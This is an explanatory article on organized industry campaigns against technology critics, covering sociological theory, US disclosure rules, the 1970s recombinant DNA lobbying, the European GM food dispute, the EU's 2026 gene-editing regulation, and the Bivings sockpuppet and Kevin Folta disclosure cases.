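# Organized campaigns against technology critics: GM food, nanotechnology and AI

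## What counter-mobilization is and how it works

Counter-mobilization is an organized effort by a technology's makers, investors or supporters to reduce the influence of its critics. A technology critic is a person or group that wants governments or companies to restrict, label, test, slow or stop a technology. Biotechnology and food companies organized against critics of genetically modified (GM) food. Promoters of nanotechnology did the same to their critics in the 2000s, as did AI companies, investors and enthusiasts between 2023 and 2026. The critics also had organizations, raised money and courted the press, and either side's claims about risk could be right or wrong.

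Ordinary lobbying is broader than counter-mobilization. A company that lobbies a legislature for a tax credit would do so even if nobody objected to its products. Counter-mobilization is a response to critics, and its organizers want to make them less believed or less able to win, or to undo the rules they have already won. *Managing Protest* (Balsiger 2014), a survey of how corporations respond to activists, makes a related distinction between state politics, where firms try to influence governments, and private politics, where firms and activists confront each other directly. The two can easily overlap. Under pressure from the agricultural industry, legislators in many US states voted for bills that made it a crime to secretly film animal abuse on farms. The industry used lobbying, but its target was a particular group of critics and the undercover filming they did best.

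Sincere disagreement differs from counter-mobilization. A toxicologist who reads the critics' evidence, finds it weak and says so in print has not mobilized anybody. If a trade group then pays for the toxicologist's travel, drafts an opinion article and finds a newspaper for it, the toxicologist has become part of a campaign without changing their views. Companies have good reason to look for people who already agree with them. The test for a campaign is therefore whether somebody organized and paid for the effort, not whether the participants are sincere.

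### Countermovements

Sociologists use a related term, "countermovement". Zald (1979), in *Macro Issues in the Theory of Social Movements*, defined a social movement as a set of mobilized preferences for social change, and a countermovement as a set of preferences opposed to those changes. Either can be on the left or the right. The preferences can exist for a long time without any organization, and Zald called such movements latent. His example was opposition to abortion. The beliefs were long established, but they became an active countermovement only after the campaign for legal abortion began to succeed.

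Zald, building on a study of community conflict that the sociologist James Coleman had published two decades earlier, gave two reasons why success on one side rouses the other. A movement threatens something its opponents value, so they expect to lose unless they act. It also gives them something definite to act against. Few people will give time or money to defend technical progress in general, but more will do so to oppose a specific bill with a hearing date.

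Zald thought a spiral of escalation was too simple an account, though. Organizations try to survive after the dispute that produced them has died down. And a very strong mobilization can discourage opponents from mobilizing because they lose hope of winning.

Zald preferred to compare movements and their opponents to nations at war. Each side has resources that count for more on some battlefields than on others, and a defeat on one moves the fighting elsewhere. When supporters of legal abortion won in the US Supreme Court, their opponents turned to contesting the use of federal funds for abortion. Zald also listed where the comparison fails: movements are loose collections of groups, some of them use only persuasion, and a government can step in as referee, which nobody does in a war between great powers. The comparison still helps with disputes over technology, where critics who fail in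 a national legislature can try the states, and companies that lose in the states can return to the national legislature.

Nuclear power, which Zald also discussed, shows how differently the two sides can be organized. The opponents had many of the features of a mass movement, while the supporters looked more like an established pressure group, with one or two leading associations. Zald found it hard to imagine the supporters marching on Washington, as the opponents had done, but they had far more technical expertise. The best-known study of how the targets of protest fight back draws partly on a 1987 chapter by Zald and Bert Useem about how movements and countermovements interact.

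### When the targets of a protest fight back

That study, *Fighting back* by the sociologists James Jasper and Jane Poulsen (1993), compared three campaigns by animal rights groups against animal experiments, in 1976–77, 1987–88 and 1988–89. The activists stopped the research in the first two and failed in the last. Earlier work had mostly explained such results by the strength of the protesters or the attitude of the state, but Jasper and Poulsen looked at the organizations under attack.

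The 1976 campaign targeted the American Museum of Natural History in New York. Two of its investigators, Lester Aronson and Madeline Cooper, had spent 15 years studying the sexual behaviour of cats, partly by surgically removing glands. The National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, funded the work. The activist Henry Spira used the Freedom of Information Act to get Aronson's grant records from 1961 onward. He then combined press exposés with letter-writing and demonstrations outside the building. The museum tried to answer, but Wade's *Animal Rights*, a 1976 report for the journal *Science*, described a public relations disaster that "seems to grow thicker with every attempt to dispel it."

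In 1988–89, animal rights activists targeted Ronald Wood, a psychologist at New York University (NYU) who used rats and eight long-tailed macaques to study the effects of inhaling crack cocaine and toluene, a solvent in glue and paint thinner. One group, Trans-Species Unlimited, published a brochure titled "Born to Be Wild...but Enslaved at NYU". Defenders of the research held a press conference at the university's medical school days before a planned protest in lower Manhattan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Medical Field Defends Use of Animals in Lab* (April 1989), and the research continued.

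Jasper and Poulsen attributed the difference to three factors. Some targets were vulnerable before the protests began, for example because of an unpopular practice or a quarrel among their own staff. Some then blundered by responding in ways that left them worse off. The third factor was the growth of a countermovement, which affected how well an organization could respond and whether it avoided blunders. They concluded that a growing movement encourages its opponents to organize and harden their positions, so many movements may win less as they become larger and more visible.

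The conclusion is plausible, but it rests on only three cases. NYU had stronger allies than the museum, but its research was also much easier to defend to the public. It studied crack in 1989, when the drug was a national preoccupation, whereas the museum operated on cats to study their sex lives. With so few campaigns, there is no way to tell how much of NYU's success came from the countermovement and how much from its subject. The sociologist Edward Walsh had applied the vulnerability idea outside animal research in 1986, to the nuclear industry at Three Mile Island, the site of the 1979 reactor accident.

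Balsiger distinguished six ways a firm can respond to its critics: it can ignore them, give in, compromise, sidestep the demand with some unrelated good work, confront them, or try to prevent protest from arising. Ignoring them often works, because activists tend to target firms that show some willingness to respond and can then hold those firms to their promises. Counter-mobilization covers confrontation and the more active forms of prevention, which can include infiltration. In Switzerland, Nestlé placed an employee of a private security company inside a local group that was researching a book about the firm.

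### The instruments

The table lists the usual instruments, roughly from most open to most coercive, and what US federal law requires their users to disclose. State law is sometimes stricter.

| Instrument | What its users want from it | What federal law makes public |
|---|---|---|
| Trade association: a body that the companies of one industry fund together | A single voice for the industry, with no one company out in front | Lobbying expenses each quarter and the issues covered, but not each member's dues |
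| Advertising | The industry's own account, in its own words, before a large public | The name of whoever paid for a broadcast advertisement, which can be a group with unnamed donors |
| Third-party spokespeople: outsiders, often academics, whom an industry recruits or helps to speak in its favour | Credibility that company staff lack | Payment for endorsing a product; no general rule covers opinions on policy |
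| Front group: an organization that presents itself as independent while serving a sponsor it does not make plain | An apparently disinterested source for the sponsor's message | For most nonprofits, a yearly tax return with spending and officers, but not donors |
| Astroturfing: presenting a paid or centrally run effort as spontaneous public support | Officials who believe that many voters care | Very little, since federal lobbying rules mainly cover direct contact with officials |
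| Election money | Friendly candidates in office, and caution among the rest | Donors to super PACs, but few donors to 501(c)(4) groups |
| Preemption: a higher level of government overriding the laws of a lower one | An end to many local rules at one stroke | Lobbying reports that name the bill, without the side the client took |
| Legal pressure: lawsuits, subpoenas and threats of them | Critics who spend their time and money on lawyers, or who fall silent | Court filings, unless sealed; a threatening letter need never become public |

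Several of these tactics are ordinary politics, and critics use them too. An advertisement with the company's name on it deceives nobody about its source, and neither does a coalition whose partners are real and say who they are. When Greenpeace attacked the Canadian logging industry over environmental damage, industry officials answered that bans and tighter rules would eliminate jobs. They won over the workers and their unions, which had their own reasons to join.

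Support counts as astroturfing when it would not exist, or would look different, without a hidden organizer. Balsiger drew here on the sociologist Edward Walker, who studied American agencies that specialize in grass-roots mobilization. For a corporate client, such an agency finds sympathetic citizens, funds their groups and supplies leaflets, while the client stays hidden. The citizens may be sincere, but a senator who gets a thousand letters cannot see what it took to produce them, and so cannot judge how strongly the writers feel.

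In disputes where science matters, companies also commission studies. The biotechnology industry paid for research on the benefits of its products and their lack of risk. Balsiger noted, with tobacco and pesticides in mind, that an industry trying to prevent regulation often doesn't have to prove safety and only needs to raise enough doubt about the harm. Likewise, critics who want a technology stopped until somebody proves it safe need to raise only a little doubt about its safety.

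Legal pressure often works before a judge rules. Nike and Coca-Cola took activists to court for altering their logos and advertisements, but in many such disputes the threat of a suit is enough to make activists back down. Volunteer groups usually cannot absorb the legal fees that a large company can treat as a routine expense.

### Super PACs and 501(c)(4) groups

Election money has the most detailed disclosure rules, and they determine what voters can find out in time. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs date from 2010, when federal courts struck down limits on independent political spending. They must report their income and spending to the Federal Election Commission and name everyone who gives them more than $200 in a year. Because reports are due on a schedule, a committee that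 starts up shortly before a primary can spend heavily and name its donors only after the vote.

A 501(c)(4) group is named after the section of the tax code on "social welfare" organizations. It may campaign on political issues without limit, and may support candidates as long as that is not its main activity. Its yearly tax return is public, but it doesn't have to disclose its donors' names to the public in that return. If it pays for advertisements that call for a candidate's election or defeat, it must report the expense to the Federal Election Commission and name the donors who gave in order to influence elections. Donors who gave for its general purposes stay anonymous.

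A company can give money to a 501(c)(4) group, which then gives to a super PAC. The super PAC names the group as its donor, as the law requires. Everyone has complied, but voters still don't know which company paid. A wealthy individual who wants stricter rules on a technology can use the same route. Ballot measures fall under state law, which generally requires campaign committees to name their contributors.

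### Four tests

Four questions apply to every campaign, whether by critics or their opponents: who paid, whether the sponsor was disclosed, whether the claims were true, and what happened to the rules. The answers are more independent of one another than either side tends to recognize in its accounts of such campaigns.

Funding is the easiest evidence to read too much into. A University of Michigan fund for research on the peaceful uses of atomic power helped pay for Zald's 1979 paper, which uses nuclear power as one of its examples. Zald disclosed the grant on the first page. The grant is a reason to check his remark that the pro-nuclear side had much more technical expertise. Readers can check it by looking at who the experts were and which side they worked for.

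Whether a group discloses its sponsor doesn't settle whether its claims are true. Suppose a manufacturer secretly sets up a citizens' group to say that a product is safe, and the product is safe. The group has deceived the public about itself but not about the product. The protest organizer at NYU spoke openly, but she told reporters that research on animals was "dangerous to mankind" and may have set medicine back, which is hard to reconcile with insulin and the polio vaccine, both of which came from animal research. Hidden sponsorship undermines claims that listeners must take on trust, because they are mistaken about whom they are trusting. It does much less damage to an argument from public data that anyone can reanalyze.

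Winning also doesn't prove that a side was right. NYU held out against the protesters in 1989. *Primates in Research* (1996), an article in the animal-protection newspaper Animal People, reported that the university had had to pay a civil penalty of $450,000 for violating the Animal Welfare Act, after a senior primate researcher at NYU complained of negligent care in Wood's laboratory. The university had won the argument over whether the experiments should continue, even though something was wrong with how it kept the animals. The penalty does not show that the protesters were right to call the research worthless.

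A bill that fails after an expensive campaign against it might have failed anyway. Records show when a vote took place and how much a campaign spent, but showing that the spending affected the vote takes separate evidence, including research on whether lobbying and campaign spending work. Framing, which means choosing which aspects of an issue to stress so that one conclusion seems natural, needs the same care because both sides do it. Spira's campaign presented a long physiological study as the mutilation of household pets, and the museum's scientists had no equally short way to explain the study's purpose.

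## The campaigns to win acceptance for genetic engineering and GM food

University biologists ran the first organized campaign against critics of genetic engineering. In 1977 and 1978 they lobbied the US Congress over bills to regulate recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join pieces of DNA from different organisms and usually grow the result in bacteria. GM food did not go on sale until more than 15 years later.

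### Biologists against Congress, 1977–78

Biologists themselves had raised the alarm. Some feared that an altered gut bacterium might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson 2010) recounts that leading experimenters agreed in 1974 to suspend their work until somebody had assessed the hazards. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to work out precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued safety guidelines in June 1976, but these did not bind private companies.

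Some local governments wanted their own rules. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard, halted recombinant DNA research for seven months before allowing it under the NIH guidelines. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills. Biologists worried most about Senator Edward Kennedy's, which would have created an 11-member national commission to license and inspect laboratories. Six of the members would have had to be people who had never worked in biological research.

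Harlyn Halvorson, a Brandeis University biologist and past president of the American Society for Microbiology, helped organize the opposition. He spoke of "an amazing coalition" to Fields in the August 1977 news report *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*. The leaders of more than two dozen scientific groups had agreed that a law should give authority to the federal health department, assign much of the safety work to local committees, and give researchers a substantial share of the seats on those committees.

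Harvard ran a parallel effort, forming a group called Friends of DNA with two other universities. The group sent a newsletter to about 75 universities and hired a representative who later registered as a lobbyist, according to *Red Tape and DNA*, Chira's 1978 article in the student newspaper. Some congressional staff found Harvard's lobbying arrogant. The sponsors and their interest were easy to identify, though. Harvard researchers complained that a Californian team had made a discovery they could have pursued themselves if Cambridge had not stopped their work.

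The biologists' best argument was new evidence about risk. In June 1977 some 50 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed unanimously that inserting DNA could not turn K12, the laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*, into an epidemic pathogen. That summer 277 participants in two research conferences signed protests against the bills. Opponents of the legislation also made weaker arguments, such as comparing it to the Soviet government's suppression of genetics under Trofim Lysenko. Sullivan questioned this comparison in *Legislating the Laboratories*, a New York Times article from the same summer, because the bills' purpose was "not to decree what is true but what is safe."

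Harvard wanted a federal law, but only if it preempted, or overrode, stricter local rules. It withdrew its support from a House bill after an amendment weakened the preemption clause. Environmental groups lobbied against preemption, and Kennedy sided with them. By March 1978 the House bill had a strong preemption clause again, and a congressional aide quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Playing to Win* called it "the Harvard bill in dressed-up form".

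None of the 12 bills became law, and two people who had worked on the issue explained this differently. Fredrickson, the director of the NIH, wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that scientists had appealed strongly to Congress and that legislators' enthusiasm for a law had then cooled. Zimmerman, a House staffer who worked on the legislation, wrote in *The Recombinant DNA Act* that a flood of amendments on minor procedural points had caused the failures of 1977, and that the most vocal scientists had misunderstood administrative law. Each had a stake, since Fredrickson's guidelines were the main alternative to a statute and Zimmerman was defending a new bill. Both could be right, because the scientists did not have to win a vote against regulation as long as Congress kept arguing while the evidence of danger grew weaker.

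Revised NIH guidelines took effect in January 1979. They exempted many experiments and relaxed the precautions for others, but the oversight committee gained more members from outside science. The health secretary, Joseph Califano, also asked regulatory agencies to use their existing powers to extend the guidelines to private companies. The biologists turned out to be largely right about the danger. In his 2000 foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the ethicist LeRoy Walters, who had served on the committee, wrote that the research had posed no unique hazards. Walters still considered the early caution reasonable and estimated that it had delayed the field by two or three years at most.

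### Europe turns away from GM food

When companies began selling GM crops widely in the mid-1990s, critics of genetic engineering had already been active for two decades. Schurman and Munro's *Ideas, thinkers, and social networks* (2006) traces the movement to a small circle of American activists and academics in the 1970s. The group had little money, few followers and no lasting victories, but it developed objections to the new industry and to the law on who could own living things. A much larger movement took up these objections in the late 1990s.

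That movement grew fastest in Europe. The first large shipments of GM soybeans arrived from the United States in late 1996. Months earlier, after years of telling the public that beef was safe, the British government had admitted that people could probably catch a fatal brain disease from cattle with "mad cow" disease. American exporters mixed GM soybeans with ordinary ones, so European food companies could not easily avoid the GM ones.

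Monsanto, the American company that had developed the soybeans, tried to win over the British public directly. In the summer of 1998 it spent about £1 million on newspaper advertisements that described the benefits of GM food. The advertisements carried the company's name and told readers how to contact its critics. They were not always accurate, and in 1999 the Advertising Standards Authority, which regulates British advertising, upheld some of the complaints about them.

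The campaign failed badly. In the autumn of 1998 Greenpeace obtained a leaked memo in which Monsanto's pollster, Stanley Greenberg, described a collapse in British support for GM food. A year later Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, told a Greenpeace conference that the company had probably antagonized more people than it had persuaded. The press was already hostile, so support might have collapsed without the advertisements. But they led people in Britain to associate the technology with one American company.

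British supermarkets then abandoned GM ingredients. Iceland, a frozen-food chain, removed them from its own-brand products in 1998. Larger chains, including Marks & Spencer, Sainsbury's and Tesco, announced similar policies in 1999, as did the British arms of Unilever and Nestlé. The European Union also approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004. In June 1999, five member states said they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM products.

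The United States, Canada and Argentina took the dispute to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. Three years later a WTO panel ruled that the EU had delayed approvals unduly and that six member states had banned particular GM products without an adequate risk assessment. The panel did not rule on whether GM food was safe. European supermarkets still did not want GM ingredients after the ruling, and the WTO had no power to make them stock GM products. In 2015 the EU let member states ban the cultivation of GM crops for reasons other than safety, and more than half of them did so.

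The sociologist Rachel Schurman, in *Fighting "frankenfoods"* (2004), attributes much of the critics' success in Europe, after two decades of failure in the United States, to the structure of the food industry. A few large supermarket chains dominated grocery sales in countries such as Britain, and they sold much of their food under their own names. They competed for shoppers' trust and gained almost nothing from GM ingredients, whose benefits went mainly to farmers and seed companies. Once one chain had dropped these ingredients, its rivals had a reason to follow. Activists could therefore succeed by putting pressure on supermarkets, without having to persuade Monsanto or a parliament.

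Events in North America support this explanation. Monsanto gave up its insect-resistant potato in 2001, after McDonald's and other large buyers rejected it. In 2004 it shelved a GM wheat because many growers feared that customers in Europe and Japan would refuse the whole North American crop. American regulators had approved the potato, and distrust over mad cow disease cannot explain either decision. In both cases, Monsanto had to reach the public through buyers who had a brand or an export market to protect.

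The European campaign also hurt the companies financially, though it is hard to say how much. Schurman and Munro note that three of the world's largest life sciences firms put their agricultural divisions up for sale between 1999 and 2001. The firms also had reason to sell because crop prices were low and medicines earned higher profits than seeds.

### The Council for Biotechnology Information

In North America the industry organized while it still had a market for GM food. Seven companies, including Monsanto, DuPont and Novartis, launched the Council for Biotechnology Information with their trade groups in April 2000. Grist, an environmental news site, reported at the time that the companies had committed $50 million a year for up to five years. The campaign opened with television commercials on the major networks, followed by print advertisements and a website. Charles Margulis of Greenpeace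 predicted that it would backfire, saying that people became concerned about GM food as soon as they heard of it.

The companies pledged as much as $250 million, but the available spending figures cover a later period and do not show whether they kept their promise in the first five years. U.S. Right to Know, a research group critical of the industry, calculated from the council's tax filings that it spent over $28 million between 2014 and 2019. That is roughly $5 million a year, about a tenth of the annual rate pledged in 2000.

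The council's methods had also changed. About half of the later money, $14.4 million, went to the public relations firm Ketchum to run GMO Answers, a website on which academics and other experts answered the public's questions. In its 2015 tax return, the council said it focused on training third-party spokespeople, particularly academics, farmers and dietitians. It also produced a children's colouring book about biotechnology. In 2019 the council closed and passed its assets, including GMO Answers, to CropLife International, the pesticide companies' trade association.

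Americans did not reject GM food as Europeans had, but the council can take only limited credit. According to the US Department of Agriculture, farmers already planted GM varieties on 54% of US soybean land in 2000, the year the council began work. By 2014 the share was 94%. Farmers chose the seeds largely because they made weeds easier to control. Most of the harvest became animal feed, oil or ingredients in processed food, where few shoppers noticed it. The council was helping the industry keep a market it already had, which is usually easier than winning back a lost one.

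The industry also had less control over its supply chain than its advertising implied. American activists had food products tested and found StarLink, a GM maize that regulators had approved only for animals because they could not rule out that it caused allergies. Companies recalled millions of dollars' worth of food. Federal health investigators later tested people who had reported reactions and found no evidence that StarLink had caused them.

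### What the safety reviews found

The industry was largely right that GM food is safe to eat. The most thorough review, *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, drew on some 900 publications. The committee found no substantiated evidence that GM crops on the market posed a greater risk to human health than conventionally bred ones. It examined animal experiments and chemical analyses, and compared long-term trends in cancer, obesity, kidney disease and other conditions in North America with those in western Europe, where people had eaten far less GM food. It found no differences that pointed to GM food as a cause.

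European research reached the same conclusion, even though European governments were much less friendly to the crops. In 2010 the European Commission summarized 130 EU-funded projects, carried out over 25 years by more than 500 independent research groups. It concluded that GM organisms were not in themselves riskier than the products of conventional breeding. These findings apply to the crops that researchers examined. Testing is still useful because a developer could add a gene for an allergen to a food plant.

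Some scientists disagreed. In 2015 about 300 people signed a statement in a scientific journal denying that any consensus on safety existed, partly because few studies had followed people or animals for long periods. Two critics of the National Academies' report, Sheldon Krimsky and Tim Schwab, argued in 2017 that six of the committee's 20 members had financial conflicts of interest that it had not disclosed. That is a fair complaint about the committee, but it does not explain similar conclusions in Europe.

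In the best-known study against GM food, published in 2012, the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini reported more tumours and earlier deaths in rats fed GM maize or a common weedkiller. The study used only ten rats of each sex per group, from a strain that often develops tumours anyway. The journal retracted the paper in 2013, and another journal republished it in 2014. Larger, publicly funded feeding studies later found no harm from the same type of maize.

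### Seeds, herbicides and consent

Many critics objected less to possible toxicity than to companies owning seeds. Farmers who bought Monsanto's patented soybeans had to agree not to save part of the harvest for replanting, as farmers had done for centuries. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the company against an Indiana farmer who had grown soybeans from the descendants of its seeds. By Monsanto's count, it had sued about 145 American farmers since 1997. That was a small fraction of its customers, but the contract restricted the others too. The companies answered that they could not recover the cost of developing a crop if every buyer could reproduce it for free.

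Herbicides were a second concern. Monsanto designed its most successful crops to survive glyphosate, the weedkiller it sold as Roundup, and farmers relied on glyphosate so heavily that resistant weeds spread. The National Academies called these weeds a major agricultural problem, but also found that insect-resistant GM crops had reduced insecticide use. They did not find that GM crops had noticeably sped up the long-term rise in American yields, which weakens the common industry argument that the world needed GM crops to feed itself.

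The third objection, about consent, does not depend on any finding of harm. A shopper may want to avoid a product because of who profits from it, for religious reasons, or out of distrust. American regulators had decided in 1992 that most GM food needed no special label, and exporters mixed GM and ordinary soybeans, so many people ate GM food without choosing to. The industry replied that GM food was no more dangerous than other food and that a label would look like a warning. Toxicology cannot settle that disagreement, which later became the subject of expensive campaigns in several American states.

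### Who paid the critics

The critics' funding is harder to add up than the council's, because most of the groups involved also work on other subjects. Schurman and Munro describe the American movement before the late 1990s as chronically short of resources. Their account relies partly on interviews with activists, who may remember having fewer resources than they did, but the movement's small size and lack of victories make it believable.

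The Genetic Literacy Project, a website that defends crop biotechnology, counted a much larger sum, about $850 million, in donations to groups critical of GM food between 2012 and 2016. Its founder has an interest in showing that critics are well funded, and the industry council had helped to pay for training events that the project co-organized. The count also includes donations to large environmental organizations, which spent much of the money on issues such as climate and wildlife, so it is better read as an upper limit on what critics spent opposing GM food than as an estimate.

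Some of the critics' money came from businesses that would gain if shoppers avoided GM food. Organic standards prohibit GM crops, so organic food is an obvious alternative for those shoppers. The group that added up the biotechnology council's spending has received more than $1 million from the Organic Consumers Association, according to its own list of donors, though its figures for the council come from public tax filings. An association whose backers included the supermarket companies Auchan and Carrefour supported Séralini's rat study. Carrefour sold products labelled as free of GM ingredients.

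No source gives comparable totals for the two sides. The council's $28 million leaves out what Monsanto and other companies spent on their own lobbying and public relations, while the $850 million includes a great deal that had nothing to do with GM food.

### Gene-edited plants in the European Union

Gene editing reopened the European dispute. Newer tools such as CRISPR let breeders change a plant's own genes at a chosen spot without adding DNA from another species. The EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that such plants fell under the existing law on GM organisms. Companies and many plant scientists objected that a plant with a small edit could be identical to one that conventional breeding could produce.

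The EU largely accepted that argument when it adopted Regulation 2026/1388 on 17 June 2026. According to the European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)*, the regulation divides gene-edited plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. Once officials have verified this, the law treats them like ordinary plants. Plants with more complex changes fall into Category 2 and still need a risk assessment, authorization and a GM label.

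Critics won some limits. At the European Parliament's request, plants edited to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides cannot enter category 1, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. Organic farmers may not use gene-edited plants of either category. But companies can still patent the plants, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* bulletin, so the old objection to seed ownership remains.

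In *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026), the trade publication AgNavigator called the change a move towards a model that the global crop companies had long advocated. ISAAA, which promotes crop biotechnology, reported in *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) that 30 European farming and food organizations had also welcomed the vote. The campaign site GMWatch conceded in its *Review 606* in October 2026 that the industry's deregulatory agenda had "borne fruit", although the restrictions on older GM crops had survived.

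Supermarkets may also have less influence than they did in 1999. Sellers must label category 1 seed as gene-edited, but not the food grown from it. Shoppers will therefore find it harder to avoid gene-edited food, and a chain that wants to promise food that isn't gene-edited will have to trace its ingredients back to the seed.

Slovakia has sued the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, over the regulation, and a German organic plant-breeding association has brought a separate case with others, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* (September 2026). The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission, and until then the old GM rules cover gene-edited plants of both categories. The Commission must still write the detailed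 procedures for verifying category 1 plants.

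## Recruited scientists and invented commentators in the GM dispute

Monsanto put its own name on the newspaper advertisements that failed in Britain in 1998, but much of the later case for GM crops came from people who seemed to have no stake in the industry. Some were professors whom companies had paid or helped, and at least two others were probably invented.

### The Mexican maize affair

On 29 November 2001, Nature published a paper by David Quist and Ignacio Chapela, biologists at the University of California, Berkeley. They reported that DNA from GM crops had got into native maize in the Mexican state of Oaxaca. Farmers first domesticated maize in Mexico, and the government had stopped the planting of GM varieties in 1998, partly to protect the local ones. In his Guardian column *The Fake Persuaders*, Monbiot (2002) called the paper a disaster for biotechnology companies, which were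 trying to persuade Mexico, Brazil and the EU to lift their embargoes on GM crops.

Messages attacking Chapela appeared the same day on AgBioWorld, an email list that more than 3,000 scientists used. Someone signing as "Mary Murphy" pointed out that Chapela sat on the board of the Pesticide Action Network, a campaign group, and so was "not exactly what you'd call an unbiased writer." A second correspondent, "Andura Smetacek", wrote that the paper had not been peer-reviewed, which was false, and that Chapela was an activist first. The next day Smetacek asked how much money Chapela took in speaking fees and travel. Hundreds of messages followed, some repeating the accusations. Senior biotechnologists called on Berkeley to dismiss Chapela.

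Jonathan Matthews, an anti-GM campaigner, and the freelance journalist Andy Rowell traced the names Murphy and Smetacek to the Bivings Group, a public relations firm that specialized in internet lobbying and had Monsanto as a client. Two years earlier, someone had used Murphy's Hotmail address to send a message mocking GM critics, which carried the name of a computer on a Bivings domain. Smetacek claimed at different times to live in London and New York, but Monbiot found nobody by that name in the electoral rolls, telephone directories or credit records of London or the United States. Smetacek also kept recommending a research centre that seemed to exist only as a website. The man who registered the site had the same name as a Bivings director.

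Bivings said it had "no knowledge of them". Murphy told Monbiot that she had "no ties to industry" but would not say whether Bivings employed her or whether Mary Murphy was her real name. AgBioWorld's moderator, C. S. Prakash, also denied any connection with the firm, although an error message on the list's website showed that the site had attempted to connect to a database on Bivings' main server.

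There is strong evidence that Murphy worked from inside Bivings, but the evidence about Smetacek is circumstantial. It is less clear what Monsanto knew. An article on the Bivings website advised clients whose involvement would look bad to have their views posted online as those of "an uninvolved third party", and a Monsanto executive praised the firm's work on the same site. But Monbiot published nothing to show that Monsanto ordered these messages or saw them in advance. Someone had to write each message by hand, which the creators of AI-written reporters could avoid two decades later.

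None of this affects whether Quist and Chapela were right. They claimed that DNA from GM crops was present in native maize and that it had broken up and scattered through the maize genome. The second claim was more alarming because it implied that inserted genes behaved unpredictably. It relied on a method for copying the unknown DNA next to a known sequence, which can easily copy the wrong stretch. Critics showed that some of the supposed evidence was ordinary maize DNA.

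Paul Christou, editor of the journal Transgenic Research, also disputed the simpler claim, writing that the pair had presented "no credible evidence" for any of their conclusions. While his editorial was circulating by email in February 2002, Mexican newspapers reported that two teams of government researchers had also found GM maize, according to *Has GM Corn 'Invaded' Mexico?* (2002), a news report in Science.

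In April Nature published two critiques, along with a reply in which Quist and Chapela offered new data and admitted misidentifying some sequences. In an editorial note, the journal said the evidence was "not sufficient to justify the publication of the original paper". Monbiot called the note a retraction, but Nature left the paper in the record and told readers to judge for themselves. GMWatch, in *Conflicts around a study of Mexican crops* (2002), pointed out that the editor had also used the word in a letter to The Guardian.

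Later fieldwork gave mixed results. Sol Ortiz-García and colleagues tested more than 150,000 seeds they had collected in Oaxaca in 2003 and 2004, and found no GM DNA. In 2009 Alma Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues reported finding some in maize from the same region, including samples from 2001. Quist and Chapela were probably right that GM DNA had reached some native maize, but they never established that it had scattered through the genome.

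Monbiot blamed the note on pressure from the campaign, though he conceded that the paper seemed to have methodological problems. Nature would have had to deal with the critiques even if nobody had invented Murphy or Smetacek. In *Immoral Maize*, Rowell (2003) quotes Chapela describing a "coordinated and paid for campaign" to discredit the finding. That may be true of the emails, but the scientists who wrote to Nature signed their names and made arguments that others could check. The emails turned the discussion to Chapela's motives on the day the paper came out, but they did not persuade Mexico to accept GM maize. The government allowed some trial plantings from 2009, and in 2025 the country wrote a ban on planting GM maize into its constitution.

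### GMO Answers and Kevin Folta

Unlike an invented commentator, a real professor can testify at a hearing or give an interview. In 2013 the Council for Biotechnology Information started GMO Answers, a website where the public could ask experts questions such as whether GM food causes cancer. The site named its industry funders. According to a New York Times investigation, *Food Industry Enlisted Academics in G.M.O. Lobbying War, Emails Show* (Lipton, 2015), Ketchum, the public relations firm that ran the site, told one academic that it would explain GM crops "in an independent voice".

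That academic was Kevin Folta, who chaired the horticultural sciences department at the University of Florida and studied the genetics of small fruit crops. He already supported GM technology when Monsanto executives approached him in the spring of 2013, after they read a blog post in which he defended it.

Ketchum also wrote some of the answers. Several times it sent Folta drafts, which he used almost word for word. He later told Lipton that this was "absolutely not the right thing" and that he now insisted on writing his own. A spokeswoman for the council said that the experts were free to revise the drafts, and that Ketchum had offered them for only a few dozen of nearly 1,000 answers. Readers could not tell which answers Ketchum had drafted.

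In August 2014 Monsanto approved a $25,000 grant so that Folta could travel more and give more talks. It was responding to his nine-page proposal for a "three tiered solution" to what he called the "biotech communications problem", according to U.S. Right to Know, the group that later obtained the emails. Folta promised one executive "a solid return on the investment". Biotechnology companies also paid for his trips to testify in Pennsylvania and Hawaii.

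Folta disclosed little of this at the time. At the Hawaii hearing he said he had not been compensated for any testimony. He had received no fee, but his listeners did not learn who had paid for the trip. In November 2014 he checked a biographical note that the journalist Keith Kloor had drafted to introduce an open letter. Folta asked for a change to the last sentence because Monsanto indirectly sponsored some outreach, and he wanted to keep the note "100% clean". The text in Folta and Kloor's emails (2014) accurately states that Monsanto sponsored none of his research but does not mention the $25,000 for outreach that the company had approved three months earlier.

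Folta defended himself by saying that he believed his statements and could support them. "Nobody ever told me what to say," he told Nature in August 2015, adding that he had never accepted fees for outreach and that his university did not require him to report travel reimbursements. The NESS (2015), a skeptics' group, described the grant as money for travel, snacks and similar costs, so that scientists would not have to pay to educate the public. Lipton found no evidence that anyone's academic work had suffered. The major scientific reviews agreed with Folta on the safety of eating GM food, but his critics had a stronger case about disclosure.

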